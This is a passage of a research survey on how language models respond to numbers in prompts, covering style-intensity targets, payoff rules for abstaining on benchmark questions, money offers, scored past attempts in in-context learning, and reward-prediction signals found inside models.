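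A fixed list of phrases from "extremely not" to "extremely" worked poorly. Zhou and colleagues got much better results by trying 20 phrases for each model and quality, measuring what each one produced, and keeping the ten that gave the most even scale. For GPT-4, the fixed list's calibration error was at least twice that of the selected phrases for four of the qualities and nearly twice for anger. The best phrases also differed between models, and sometimes so did their order. For level 3 of formality, the best phrase was "highly inappropriate" for GPT-4 and "neutral" for Llama-2 70B.

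Describing a target in words therefore doesn't remove the difficulty, because a model can understand every word of "somewhat formal" and still produce the wrong amount of formality. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026), Claude Haiku had the reverse task of turning vague words into numerical settings. It kept the broad order of intensity but lost the finer distinctions.

A developer can correct some of the mismatch between requested and actual scores by calibrating the requests, without changing the model. If a request for 7 produces a 5 and a request for 9 produces a 7, the program can send 9 whenever the user wants 7. This works only if the actual score rises steadily with the requested one, and it can't extend the range of scores the model produces. A developer can also define what each level means. *SAC* (2025) scores the intensity of a personality trait from 1 to 5 on several dimensions,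 such as how often it appears and how deep it goes, which gives a model more information than a number alone.

### Changing one quality without the others

A user who asks for a text that is harder to read usually doesn't want it to be more formal too. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured these unrequested changes by asking models to rewrite news articles, Reddit posts, passages from novels and other texts. Programs scored each text for reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. The requests used words to describe the desired changes, such as "slightly more formal", and left at least one of these qualities unmentioned.

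The measurements treat a text as a point in a space with one dimension per quality. Suppose a request implies raising reading difficulty by 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rewrite raises it by 0.25 and also raises formality by 0.26. The rewrite has fallen short by half of the requested change, so its miscalibration is 0.5. The side effects are the share of the total movement that went in a direction nobody asked for:

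0.26 / √(0.25² + 0.26²) = 0.72.

That made-up rewrite is close to what Chang and colleagues found. For Llama 3.3 70B, the median side-effect score was 0.718, so a typical rewrite moved about as far in unrequested directions as in the requested one. Larger models were better at making changes of the right size, but their side effects were hardly smaller. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version.

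When asked for harder text, Llama 3.3 also made it more formal, probably because difficult writing is usually formal. It did worse when the prompt asked for harder but less formal text (a median error of 0.535) than when it asked for both to change in the same direction (0.404). Rewards-in-Context had similar trouble with pairs of rewards that rise together, which could have come from that method's training data. Here the same problem appears in models with no reward training of this sort and no digits in the prompt.

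More detailed instructions improved the size of the changes but left the side effects severe, even when the prompt told the model not to change anything else. Sampling many rewrites and keeping the best one helped, so the models could write the right text but rarely did. Reinforcement learning that penalized the distance from the request helped more. In a test with only difficulty and formality, it cut the average error of an 8-billion-parameter model from 0.300 to 0.119, compared with 0.210 for the best of 128 samples from the original model. Like the earlier experiments with target scores, these results suggest that models follow a request much better when training penalizes them for missing it.

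### The answering threshold

With a payoff rule, there's a correct way to respond to the numbers. Suppose a right answer earns r points, a wrong one earns w, and declining earns s. If the chance of being right is q, the model should answer when

q × r + (1 − q) × w > s,

which means that

q > (s − w) / (r − w).

When declining earns 0 and the payoffs for right and wrong answers are (4, −1), a model should answer if its chance of being right is above 1/5. With payoffs of (1, −8), the threshold is 8/9. A blind guess on a four-option question is right 25% of the time, so under (4, −1) a model should always answer.

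Wu and colleagues tested six pairs of payoffs on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. They compared how often the model refused to answer with how often it refused a pure gamble with the same payoffs, in which it could open one of four boxes or walk away. One box contains a prize, so the chance of winning is 25%, the same as for a random guess on GPQA. They measured the refusal rate for the gamble across 100 rewordings.

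| Points for right and wrong | Threshold | GPT-4o refuses | Claude 3.5 Sonnet refuses | Gemini 1.5 Pro refuses | All three in the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and −1 | 100% | 7% | 42% | 6% | 93 to 99% |
| 1 and −8 | 89% | 6% | 22% | 5% | 97 to 100% |
| 1 and −4 | 80% | 4% | 16% | 4% | 98 to 100% |
| 4 and −1 | 20% | 4% | 6% | 5% | 2 to 8% |
| 8 and −1 | 11% | 3% | 6% | 3% | 0 to 5% |
| 1 and 0 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 2% | 0% |

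The models almost always refused more of the science questions as the payoffs got harsher, but they responded far too weakly. GPT-4o's scores imply that it got about 52% of these questions right when it had to answer them all. Under (1, −8), even a GPT-4o that knew exactly which of its answers were wrong should have refused 48% of the time, but the real model refused 6% of the time.

The first row is the most informative because refusing is always the best move there, and a model can recognize this without estimating its own confidence. Poor calibration therefore can't explain why GPT-4o and Gemini answered more than 90% of the questions. An inability to read 0 and −1 can't explain it either, since the same models nearly always declined the gamble.

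Wu and colleagues also read 100 samples of the models' written reasoning for each task. The models calculated expected values in 95 of the gambles but in only 4 of the answers to science questions, and all 4 calculations were correct. In the other 96 answers, the models judged the risk without calculating it. In one of these, the model put its confidence at 95% but declined to answer because "the potential loss outweighs the potential gain". At that confidence, answering had an expected value of 0.55 points, so the model was too cautious, and calculating this value would have revealed the error.

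### Separating the steps

If the models have the right skills but don't combine them, asking for one skill at a time should help. Wu and colleagues compared four kinds of prompt. The first was an ordinary question with no payoffs, and the second included the payoffs. In the third, the model had to answer, estimate its confidence and then decide whether to submit the answer, all in one response. The fourth split those steps into separate prompts, and a program copied each result into the next prompt.

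The table gives average scores for six models, as a fraction of the points for answering every question correctly. MMLU covers a broad range of school and university subjects, and MedQA uses questions from medical licensing exams.

| Prompt | MMLU at (1, −8) | MedQA at (1, −8) | GPQA at (1, −8) | GPQA at (4, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payoffs | −0.41 | −0.62 | −3.66 | 0.35 |
| Payoffs stated | −0.36 | −0.57 | −3.47 | 0.34 |
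| Three steps in one prompt | −0.39 | −0.60 | −3.43 | 0.33 |
| Separate prompts | 0.01 | −0.16 | −1.31 | 0.30 |

Stating the payoffs helped a little under the harsh rule. Listing the steps in one prompt added almost nothing, while splitting them into separate prompts raised the GPQA score from −3.47 to −1.31. All of these prompts stated the payoffs in the same digits, so the digits weren't the obstacle.

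Even with that improvement, all six models scored below 0 on GPQA when given separate prompts. A program that refuses every question would have done better, with a score of 0. GPT-4o came closest, at −0.05. Under the milder payoffs, separate prompts lowered scores because the models declined questions they should have answered. GPT-4o mini's score at (4, −1) fell from 0.25 to 0.12.

Using separate prompts also usually made the models' confidence estimates more accurate, particularly when the second prompt showed only the answer's letter, without the reasoning behind it. A model may well be overconfident in an answer after reading its own argument for it. Part of the gain therefore probably comes from better estimates of q, so the results at (1, −8) are weaker evidence about combining skills than the refusals at (0, −1), where q doesn't matter.

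Wu and colleagues ran the four prompts on two reasoning models as well, using GPQA.

| Prompt | o3-mini at (1, −8) | DeepSeek-R1 at (1, −8) | o3-mini at (1, −4) | DeepSeek-R1 at (1, −4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payoffs | −1.69 | −1.68 | −0.50 | −0.49 |
| Payoffs stated | −1.74 | −1.41 | −0.54 | −0.47 |
| Three steps in one prompt | −1.94 | −1.68 | −2.74 | −2.72 |
| Separate prompts | −0.52 | −0.23 | −0.06 | −0.17 |

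These models knew more science, so they lost fewer points, but stating the payoffs made little difference to their scores. They had room to calculate but evidently didn't use it for the decision. Separate prompts raised both models' scores a lot, though they remained below 0.

The two scores near −2.7 look like an artefact. Random guessing at (1, −4) earns 0.25 − 0.75 × 4 = −2.75 on average, but it's hard to believe that asking for three steps reduced both models to guessing when the same prompt didn't at (1, −8). A fault in extracting the answers from the models' responses seems more likely.

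The explanation is still somewhat uncertain. If the models answered the science questions out of exam habit, a prompt that breaks the habit might fix the problem without separate steps.

### Confidence thresholds in test questions

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes adding payoff rules to existing benchmarks. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so a model that always guesses looks better than one that admits uncertainty. Under the proposal, the prompt must state the rule. Otherwise, developers would have to agree on a single correct penalty, and models would be scored without being told the penalty.

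A tester can write the same threshold in several ways.

| Rule | Right | Wrong | Declining | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, at 75% | 1 | −3 | 0 | 75% |
| *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), at 75% | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 | 75% |
| A paraphrase in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 75% |
| *I-CALM* (2026) | 1 | −1 | 0.4 | 70% |

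A model that used the numbers properly would make the same decisions under the first three rules, but one that reacts to how alarming a penalty looks would decline more often under the first, which deducts 3 points for a mistake, than under the third, which deducts none. Rules with the same threshold can use numbers of very different sizes. At a threshold of 99%, the first rule deducts 99 points for a mistake, while the second never deducts more than 1.

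These prompts are also easy to get wrong. The preprint of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a penalty of 2 points for a 75% confidence threshold, but its own formula gives 3. A prompt with the 2-point penalty would instruct the model to answer only when it is more than 75% confident, even though answering would raise its expected score at any confidence above 67%.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports how 11 frontier models responded to stated penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 points for wrong answers. The questions came from GPQA, MedQA and a set of school maths problems. The prompts allowed the models to abstain and told them to maximize their expected score. The models almost never abstained, and their accuracy barely changed with the penalty. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. A model that answers everything and gets 95% right earns 0.95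 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05 points per question, while one that always abstains earns 0.

*Honesty over Accuracy* attributes this to training. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers usually gives a refusal no more credit than a mistake, so it doesn't teach a model when to decline to answer. The models could follow the required format, mention the penalty and sometimes discuss their uncertainty, but they didn't use any of this to decide whether to answer. These were the leading models of late 2025, and newer ones may behave differently, especially if developers have since trained them on similar scoring rules.

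A higher refusal rate doesn't show that a model is using the stated threshold, because telling it that it may say "I don't know" can make it decline more often whatever the threshold is. Its refusals also have to change with the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* separates the two effects by varying the threshold, including a threshold of 0, and by rewording the same rule. In another version, the prompt states how likely a candidate answer is to be correct, so the model only has to compare two percentages. If a model passes that version but fails with its own answers, the failure isn't due to trouble comparing numbers.

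Other designs use the model's own confidence. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), the model states its confidence next to its answer and only the penalty changes between prompts, so a tester can check each decision against the model's own estimate. With a penalty of 4, answering at a stated confidence of 60% is a mistake by that estimate, even if the answer turns out to be right. When a model declines to answer, I-CALM's prompt asks for its best guess anyway, which shows how many of the declined questions it would have got right.

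The earlier experiments by He and colleagues show that a model with 4 billion parameters can learn to follow a stated confidence target when its training rewards it for doing so. The use of numbers is therefore unlikely to explain the frontier models' failure. A developer who can't retrain a model can more simply ask it to state its confidence and have an ordinary program compare that with the threshold, since the program will always make the comparison correctly. The confidence estimate still has to be accurate, and some methods train models for that.

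### Offers of money

Payoffs in points are artificial, and a model may treat them as part of a test, whereas prices appear throughout its training data. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) asked six models to act as a user's assistant and accept or decline offers such as a refund for waiting another hour for an appointment. The offers ranged from €0.10 to €1,000 in exchange for waiting, walking, going hungry or receiving an electric shock.

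In most cases, a model declined offers below some cutoff and accepted nearly all of those above it. This is good evidence that models can rank amounts of money inside a longer prompt and act on the ranking. They did much better when they had to make a yes-or-no decision, weighing one amount against one inconvenience, than when they faced penalties for wrong answers. Only the cutoff was erratic. These are the amounts at which each model accepted an hour's wait half of the time.

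| Model | Original prompt | Same offer, user writes in the first person | Original prompt, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €1.19 | under €0.10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €0.92 | €0.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | €1.82 | €4.41 | €1.51 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €2.49 | €3.23 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.93 | €0.55 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €6.74 | €10.50 |

An hour of waiting has no correct price, so differences between models aren't necessarily errors. But replacing "the user" with "I" in the prompt doesn't change the value of the user's hour, yet it cut GPT-4o's price by more than half and more than doubled DeepSeek's. Translating the prompt into Chinese raised Llama's price from under €1 to over €1,000.

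Some models also tended to refuse offers of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000, even though they accepted smaller sums for the same inconvenience. DeepSeek did this with waiting and Llama with hunger. A model that used only the size of the amount couldn't behave this way. Models may associate round sums with scams or made-up examples. The format could also contribute, because the prompts spelled out euros and cents separately, and "10 euros and 0 cents" is odd wording.

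Most of the models also turned down free money in at least one scenario, such as €1,000 for waiting 0 minutes. When asked why, they often said the offer was suspicious. They had read the numbers correctly but drawn a conclusion from them that the experimenters hadn't intended. Target rewards may have special values too. If a model treats 0.0 or 4.0 as more than a point on the scale, the obtained reward could jump at that target, and a test that uses only round targets wouldn't reveal the jump.

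In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, choose between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. One set of questions raised the price of the better product by up to a factor of two and kept the descriptions fixed. Another kept the prices fixed and slightly changed the description of the better product. A language model had scored the descriptions for quality from 0 to 100, but the models making the choice were not given the scores.

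Sun and colleagues could measure these effects in ten of the models, all of which preferred lower prices and higher quality. Doubling the price of the better product relative to the standard one made the models choose it 15 percentage points less often on average, while doubling its relative quality score made them choose it 44 points more often. So a stated number changed the choices in the right direction, but the words around it seem to have had a larger effect.

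The two figures aren't quite comparable. There is no reason to treat doubling a quality score as equivalent to doubling a price, and the descriptions varied only a little in quality, so the 44-point figure probably extrapolates beyond the range tested. A buyer with plenty of money could also reasonably care more about a knife's quality than its price. A weak response to price therefore doesn't prove that the models neglected the number.

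The effect of context is harder to defend. Each prompt could include a sentence about the purchase, for example that the buyer had earned a small treat or was just replacing something. The products and prices stayed the same, but the average model was more than twice as likely to choose the better product after a sentence that suggested pleasure as after one that suggested practicality. The effect of a number in a prompt can therefore depend heavily on a sentence unrelated to the number. People do this too, though, and the sentence does give some information about what the buyer wants.

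Users sometimes offer the model money, such as a $200 tip for a good answer. Such an offer is closer to a target reward than a price is, because it attaches a number to the quality of the response. But it isn't a full payoff rule, since the user rarely says what counts as good or what happens if the answer isn't. A better answer after the offer wouldn't show that the model had used the amount. The word "tip" may simply work as a request for more effort, much as asking for a 10 out of 10 slightly improved the answers of a model that had never trained with scores.

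A controlled test would ask a model the same questions with no tip offered, with a tip of unspecified size, and with tips of $1, $20, $190 and $200. If every offer helped equally, the amount would have no effect. Steady improvement from $1 to $200 would suggest that the amount mattered. Comparing $190 with $200 would help detect the kind of jump at round sums that Cedro and colleagues found.

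## Experiments with scored past attempts in the prompt

A scored history contains the rewards of earlier attempts, unlike an offer of money or points, which describes a reward before the model acts. In this made-up example, a hardware shop wants a subject line for its newsletter, and the score is the percentage of readers who opened the email.

| Attempt | Subject line | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blocked drain? Try this first | 34 |
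| 2 | Spring offers on plungers and drain cleaner | 12 |
| 3 | Five tools every home needs | 21 |

The prompt contains these three results and an instruction to write a fourth subject line with a higher score. The model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, stay fixed, so the model can learn from the results only through the prompt. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning.

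"Dripping tap? Check the washer" would be a good fourth attempt, because it keeps the household problem and the question from the highest-scoring line. But a model could write it without using the scores, since its training data includes plenty of advice about subject lines. A model that imitates the latest attempt might write "Six tools every garden needs". A model that repeats the first line with a word changed has used the scores only to find the largest one.

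Swapping the 34 and the 12 would help separate these cases. A model that uses the scores should then write about spring offers. If it still writes about dripping taps, the scores didn't produce that line. Researchers can also delete the scores, shuffle them, round them or make them all equal while leaving the attempts in place.

Without such a control, improvement over many attempts means little, because more attempts give more chances of success. Song and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to reach 24. The model solved 6% of the problems in one attempt. With 50 independent attempts, no history in the prompt, and a checker to pick out any correct answer, it solved 49%.

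### When a program sorts the history

In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang and colleagues used scored histories mainly to write better prompts. One model wrote short instructions for school maths problems, a second model solved problems with each instruction, and the second model's accuracy was the instruction's score. The history contained the 20 best instructions so far, sorted from worst to best, and each round produced eight new ones. The search started from "Let's solve the problem", which gave 60.8% accuracy on the test problems, and found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which gave 80.2%.

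The scores in this task contain information that a model could hardly infer from the wording. "Let's think step by step" gave 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together" gave 60.5%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which combines the two, gave only 49.4%.

Yang and colleagues compared three versions of the history on maths problems and questions about sports. One rounded the scores to whole percentages, another sorted them into 20 levels, and the third left them out. They found that the scores helped the model write better instructions, but drew no conclusion about the finer rounding. The version without scores still listed the instructions from worst to best, so the scores apparently added something to the ranking. The model may have used them to see how large the differences were, or they may just have made the ranking harder to overlook. Shuffling the scores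 while keeping the instructions in the same order would help distinguish these explanations.

Listing the best instructions last also worked better than listing them first or in random order, although every version included the same scores. A model that relied entirely on the scores would have done equally well with any order. Yang and colleagues suggest that models tend to imitate whatever is closest to the end of the prompt. If so, putting the best instructions last would help even a model that ignored the scores.

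Sorting also weakens the example of the two hidden numbers. If the list is already sorted by score, a model can get from (8, 7), (8, 6) and (8, 5) to (8, 4) by continuing the sequence, without using the scores.

The program also kept only the best 20 attempts. With this selection, even random variations on the kept attempts would tend to improve over many rounds, so the improvement doesn't show how much the model used the scores. The same is true of any system that shows a model earlier computer programs with their scores and also selects which programs to keep.

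Most later studies of this kind of search address other questions and do not isolate the effect of the scores. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) repeats the method with Gemini Pro and Llama-2 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, and emphasizes the limitations of small models. *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers* (2026) separates failures to understand a problem's structure from errors in carrying out a solution.

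*Prompt reinforcing for long-term planning of large language models* (2025) comes closer, with a test that reversed 20%, 40% or 60% of the outside evaluations used to improve a prompt. The system also received written feedback on each turn of a conversation. This feedback didn't depend on the evaluations and made up for some of the errors. So a system that uses scores can still tolerate wrong ones if it has another source of information.

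### Buttons with unknown payoffs

In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, tested models on a bandit problem with five buttons and 100 presses. The best button gave 1 point 60% of the time, and each of the others did so 40% of the time. The buttons' names didn't indicate which was best, so a model could identify it only from the rewards.

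They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Some prompts listed every press and its reward, while others summarized the number of presses and the average reward for each button. A run counted as a failure if the model never pressed the best button in the second half. These are some of the results for GPT-4, with ten runs for each prompt, and for two simple programs.

| Player | Rounds in which it chose the button with the highest average so far | Failed runs |
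|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, full list | 52% | 50% |
| GPT-4, summary | 99% | 60% |
| GPT-4, summary, hint to explore and written reasoning | 69% | 0% |
| Program that always chooses the highest average | 100% | 48% |
| Thompson sampling, a standard bandit method | 62% | 1% |

With a summary and no other help, GPT-4 chose the button with the highest average reward almost every time, so it could evidently compare the averages and act on them. With the full list, it chose that button only about half the time, although the list contained the same information and every reward was a 0 or a 1. GPT-4 therefore seems to have had more trouble collecting and averaging each button's rewards than reading any one of them. The two results aren't exactly comparable, because each model's choices produced a different history.

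GPT-4 still failed often with the summary because always choosing the button with the highest average is a poor strategy. Suppose the best button gives 0 points on its first press and another button gives 1. A player that always follows the averages may never press the best button again. A player has to try buttons with lower averages to find out whether they are actually worse. Failure at a bandit problem is therefore weak evidence that a model misread the rewards.

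Only GPT-4 with a summary, a hint and written reasoning succeeded. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that the summary is important, since the full list with the same hint and reasoning failed more often. In a longer test, with 200 presses per run and 40 runs per setup, about one run failed with the summary (3%) and about five failed with the full list (12%). Chance could easily explain that difference, and the median reward was higher with the full list. The models date from 2023, and newer ones may average a list of zeros and ones much more reliably.

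### Feedback on right and wrong answers

Bandit problems require a model to use the rewards but give it little else to learn from. *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) used tasks where a model's language skills also help. The model had to sort customers' requests into categories, such as "declined transfer", without seeing a list of the categories. The history recorded each request, the model's guess and a sentence stating whether the guess was right.

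In their most stable method, each prompt included a random tenth of the past guesses. The table shows the final accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B at sorting banking requests into 77 categories and more general requests into 150.

| History | Banking requests | General requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2% | 24.6% |
| Guesses without feedback | 30.8% | 38.8% |
| Guesses with all feedback reversed | 28.2% | 44.8% |
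| Guesses with 10% of feedback reversed | 39.4% | 58.6% |
| Guesses with true feedback | 45.8% | 58.2% |
| Wrong guesses only | 21.4% | 20.8% |
| Right guesses only | 66.0% | 81.4% |

The model did better with true feedback than with reversed feedback, by 17.6 percentage points on banking requests and 13.4 on general requests. Both versions attached feedback to the model's own guesses, so the difference is fairly direct evidence that the model used the meaning of the feedback.

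Monea and colleagues describe the gains without feedback, or with reversed feedback, as negligible. That description fits their tests with the full history in the prompt, but not the results in this table. Guesses without feedback raised accuracy by about 14 points on each task, 40 to 50% of the gain from guesses with true feedback. Earlier guesses probably help by showing the model what the requests and categories look like.

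Deleting the wrong guesses from the history gave the best results. With only the right guesses, accuracy was 64.8% on banking requests and 83.6% on general requests, compared with 18.4% and 17.0% when the history included both right and wrong guesses. The large drop suggests that the model imitated categories in its history even when the next sentence labeled them wrong. A wrong guess is less informative because it rules out only one of 77 categories, but that alone should do little harm.

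The highest scores in the table are misleading as evidence about whether models can use rewards. When a program uses the rewards to remove every wrong guess, the model only has to imitate the guesses that remain.

In another test, Monea and colleagues replaced the category names with meaningless labels, each made up of the word "label" and a number. Llama's accuracy on the general requests rose from 0.8% to 27.6% when the history contained only correct guesses. Without a reward signal, accuracy on tasks with these labels didn't improve. Guesses alone evidently helped only when the model could use the meaning of the category names.

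Monea and colleagues deliberately turned the rewards into sentences to avoid the difficulty of reading numbers, so these experiments don't test whether a model can read a numerical reward. They do show that a model can fail to use feedback even in plain English, so a failure to use a numerical score may have a cause other than trouble with digits.

### Scores set to zero

Song and colleagues put all past attempts in the prompt, including the failures, with their rewards as numbers. In the Game of 24, GPT-4.1 both made the attempts and scored each step, giving 3 if 24 was surely reachable from that step and 0 if it was impossible. The prompts alternated between asking for a completely different attempt and asking for one that would earn higher rewards.

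After 50 attempts, the model had solved 90% of the problems at least once. Two methods that used written criticism solved 44% and 47%. The scores may have been better feedback than the criticism, but the methods also gave the model different instructions.

Song and colleagues then found that the results got worse when they set every score to 0 or removed the scores. They take this as a sign that the model learns from its rewards, but both tests also changed something else.

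On this scale, a score of 0 means that 24 is out of reach, so a history full of zeros marks every step as a failure, including the good ones. The model might then abandon a promising approach it would have kept without scores. Setting every score to 3 would be a useful second test, because it would also remove the differences between attempts without marking any of them as failures.

In the test without scores, the prompt always asked for something completely different from earlier attempts, never for an improvement on them. A version with scores that always asked for higher rewards did about as well as the full method, so the instruction, rather than the missing scores, may explain part of the drop in performance.

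In another test, GPT-4.1 mini tried to reproduce the abstracts of 30 papers from their titles alone. The papers were published after its training data ended, so it couldn't have memorized them. The score measured how much of the real abstract's wording appeared in the attempt. With its scored past attempts in the prompt, the model reached 0.59 over 200 attempts, while the best of 1,024 independent attempts reached 0.44.

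The model may well have used the scores to work out which words belonged in the abstract. But this score doesn't penalize extra words, so a longer attempt with more varied vocabulary tends to score higher. Seeing a history of long attempts could lead the model to write still longer ones, whatever scores were attached to that history. Repeating the test with shuffled scores and a fixed length would show how much of the improvement depended on the numbers.

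### Scores reversed, randomized or removed

Kwon and colleagues ran more direct controls on six models and four benchmarks. Randomizing or removing the scores affected the models' improvement as little as reversing them did. This was true even when the prompt told the models to explore, build on what had worked, or reason about the rewards.

Randomized scores avoid the main problem with a history of zeros, because the prompt still contains both high and low rewards. Reversed scores are an even harder test, because a model that used them properly should produce attempts more like its worst ones. These controls are more convincing than the zero-score test, and they suggest that improvement with a scored history usually depends little on the scores.

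The models don't seem to have been copying their best attempts either. Kwon and colleagues also shuffled or corrupted the attempts themselves, and the altered attempts helped as much as the real ones. The researchers suggest that the general form of the input and the presence of examples matter more than the rewards. Developers who want to improve an agent's memory may therefore gain more from choosing what kind of material to store than from refining how they score it.

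Despite these results, models can sometimes learn from rewards in a prompt. GPT-4 couldn't have followed the averages of arbitrary buttons without using the rewards, and Llama did better with true feedback than with reversed feedback. A reward probably matters less when the model has other information to use. On a familiar task, the model may already have learned what a good answer looks like, so a score adds little, but when the buttons or labels are meaningless, the reward is the only information about which one to choose.

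The newsletter example falls between these extremes. Training gives a model some information about good subject lines, but not about which ones this shop's readers prefer. A useful benchmark would include several groups of readers with different tastes and give the model the same subject lines with each group's scores in turn. If the new subject line written from each group's scores suited that group better than the lines written from other groups' scores, the difference must have come from the scores.

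### Reward signals inside the model

Kwon and colleagues conclude that models read the rewards, even though the rewards have little effect. Song and colleagues found signs that Qwen3-32B reads them. They took five attempts at a writing task and randomly labelled each with a reward of 1 or 10. For comparison, they also labelled all five with a reward of 1. They then measured how much each attention head, a component that draws information from earlier parts of the text, attended to each attempt.

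Of 2,048 attention heads, 597 attended significantly more or less to an attempt depending on its reward, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Of the 597, 249 attended more to attempts labelled 10, and 348 attended more to those labelled 1. Because the labels were random, the quality of the attempts can't explain the pattern.

The effect on each head could still be tiny. With 500 measurements per head, a correlation of about 0.09 is enough for statistical significance, and at that level the reward explains less than 1% of the variation in attention. The test also used only two rewards, 1 and 10, so the heads may distinguish them without representing the values in between. Even if attention changes, the model's output might not.

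Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for a more specific signal in Llama 3 70B and tested whether it affected the model's choices. Many reinforcement learning programs learn from a reward-prediction error, the difference between how well an action turned out and how well the program expected it to turn out:

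error = reward + γ × value of the best next action − expected value.

The factor γ sets how much later rewards count. Suppose a player expects 5 points from going left. Going left earns no points immediately but leads to a room where the best action is worth 10. If γ is 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4, so the player should expect more points from going left next time.

Llama played a similar game, in which it chose left or right to enter one of two rooms, then chose again to receive a reward. Over 30 rounds, it did clearly better than chance and often found the best route, while the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 did no better than chance. A formula that used prediction errors and counted later rewards matched the larger model's choices better than one that counted only immediate rewards. A formula that repeated frequent choices predicted Llama's choices worse than chance,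 so Llama wasn't just copying its most common past actions.

To find the signal, Demircan and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature about halfway through Llama's layers had a correlation of 0.58 with the prediction error. Because they picked the best match from many features, the correlation alone could exaggerate the resemblance.

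The interventions are stronger evidence. When the researchers set that feature to zero before each choice, Llama played significantly worse and its choices looked less like those of a program that learns from prediction errors. Switching off the feature least correlated with prediction error didn't have that effect on its choices. Setting the first feature to a strongly negative value also weakened the signals for expected reward in later layers.

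In a second experiment, Llama read the moves of a learning program finding its way across a five-by-five grid and had to predict the next move. The program received +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering any other square. In a control version of the prompt, the moves were identical but each reward was randomly +1 or −1. Llama predicted the moves better with the true rewards. Switching off four features that tracked the prediction error made its predictions much worse, while switching off four unrelated features had little effect.

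So a language model can use numerical rewards in its prompt, at least when there are only a few actions and the rewards are simple. Random rewards may also have hurt Llama's performance by making the record less orderly, which would explain some of the difference between the two prompts.

Prediction errors aren't specific to rewards, however. Demircan and colleagues found a similar signal when Llama read a random sequence of connected places with no rewards in it. Switching off the feature that most closely matched this signal lowered Llama's accuracy at predicting the next place from 24.3% to 18.9%. Some of what looks like learning from rewards may therefore come from a more general ability to notice when a sequence departs from what came before. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) offers a small hint that rewards can add something to this ability. It studied a transformer that navigated grids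 and mazes. The activations for the rewarded location were sometimes further from those for other locations when the transformer's history contained the real rewards than when every reward was set to 0.

The same kind of intervention could help explain why scores had so little effect in the experiments by Kwon and colleagues. Researchers could swap two scores in a history, then check whether the model's internal signals for those attempts also swap and whether its next attempt changes. If the signals swap but the next attempt stays the same, the model encoded the scores correctly but did not use them.
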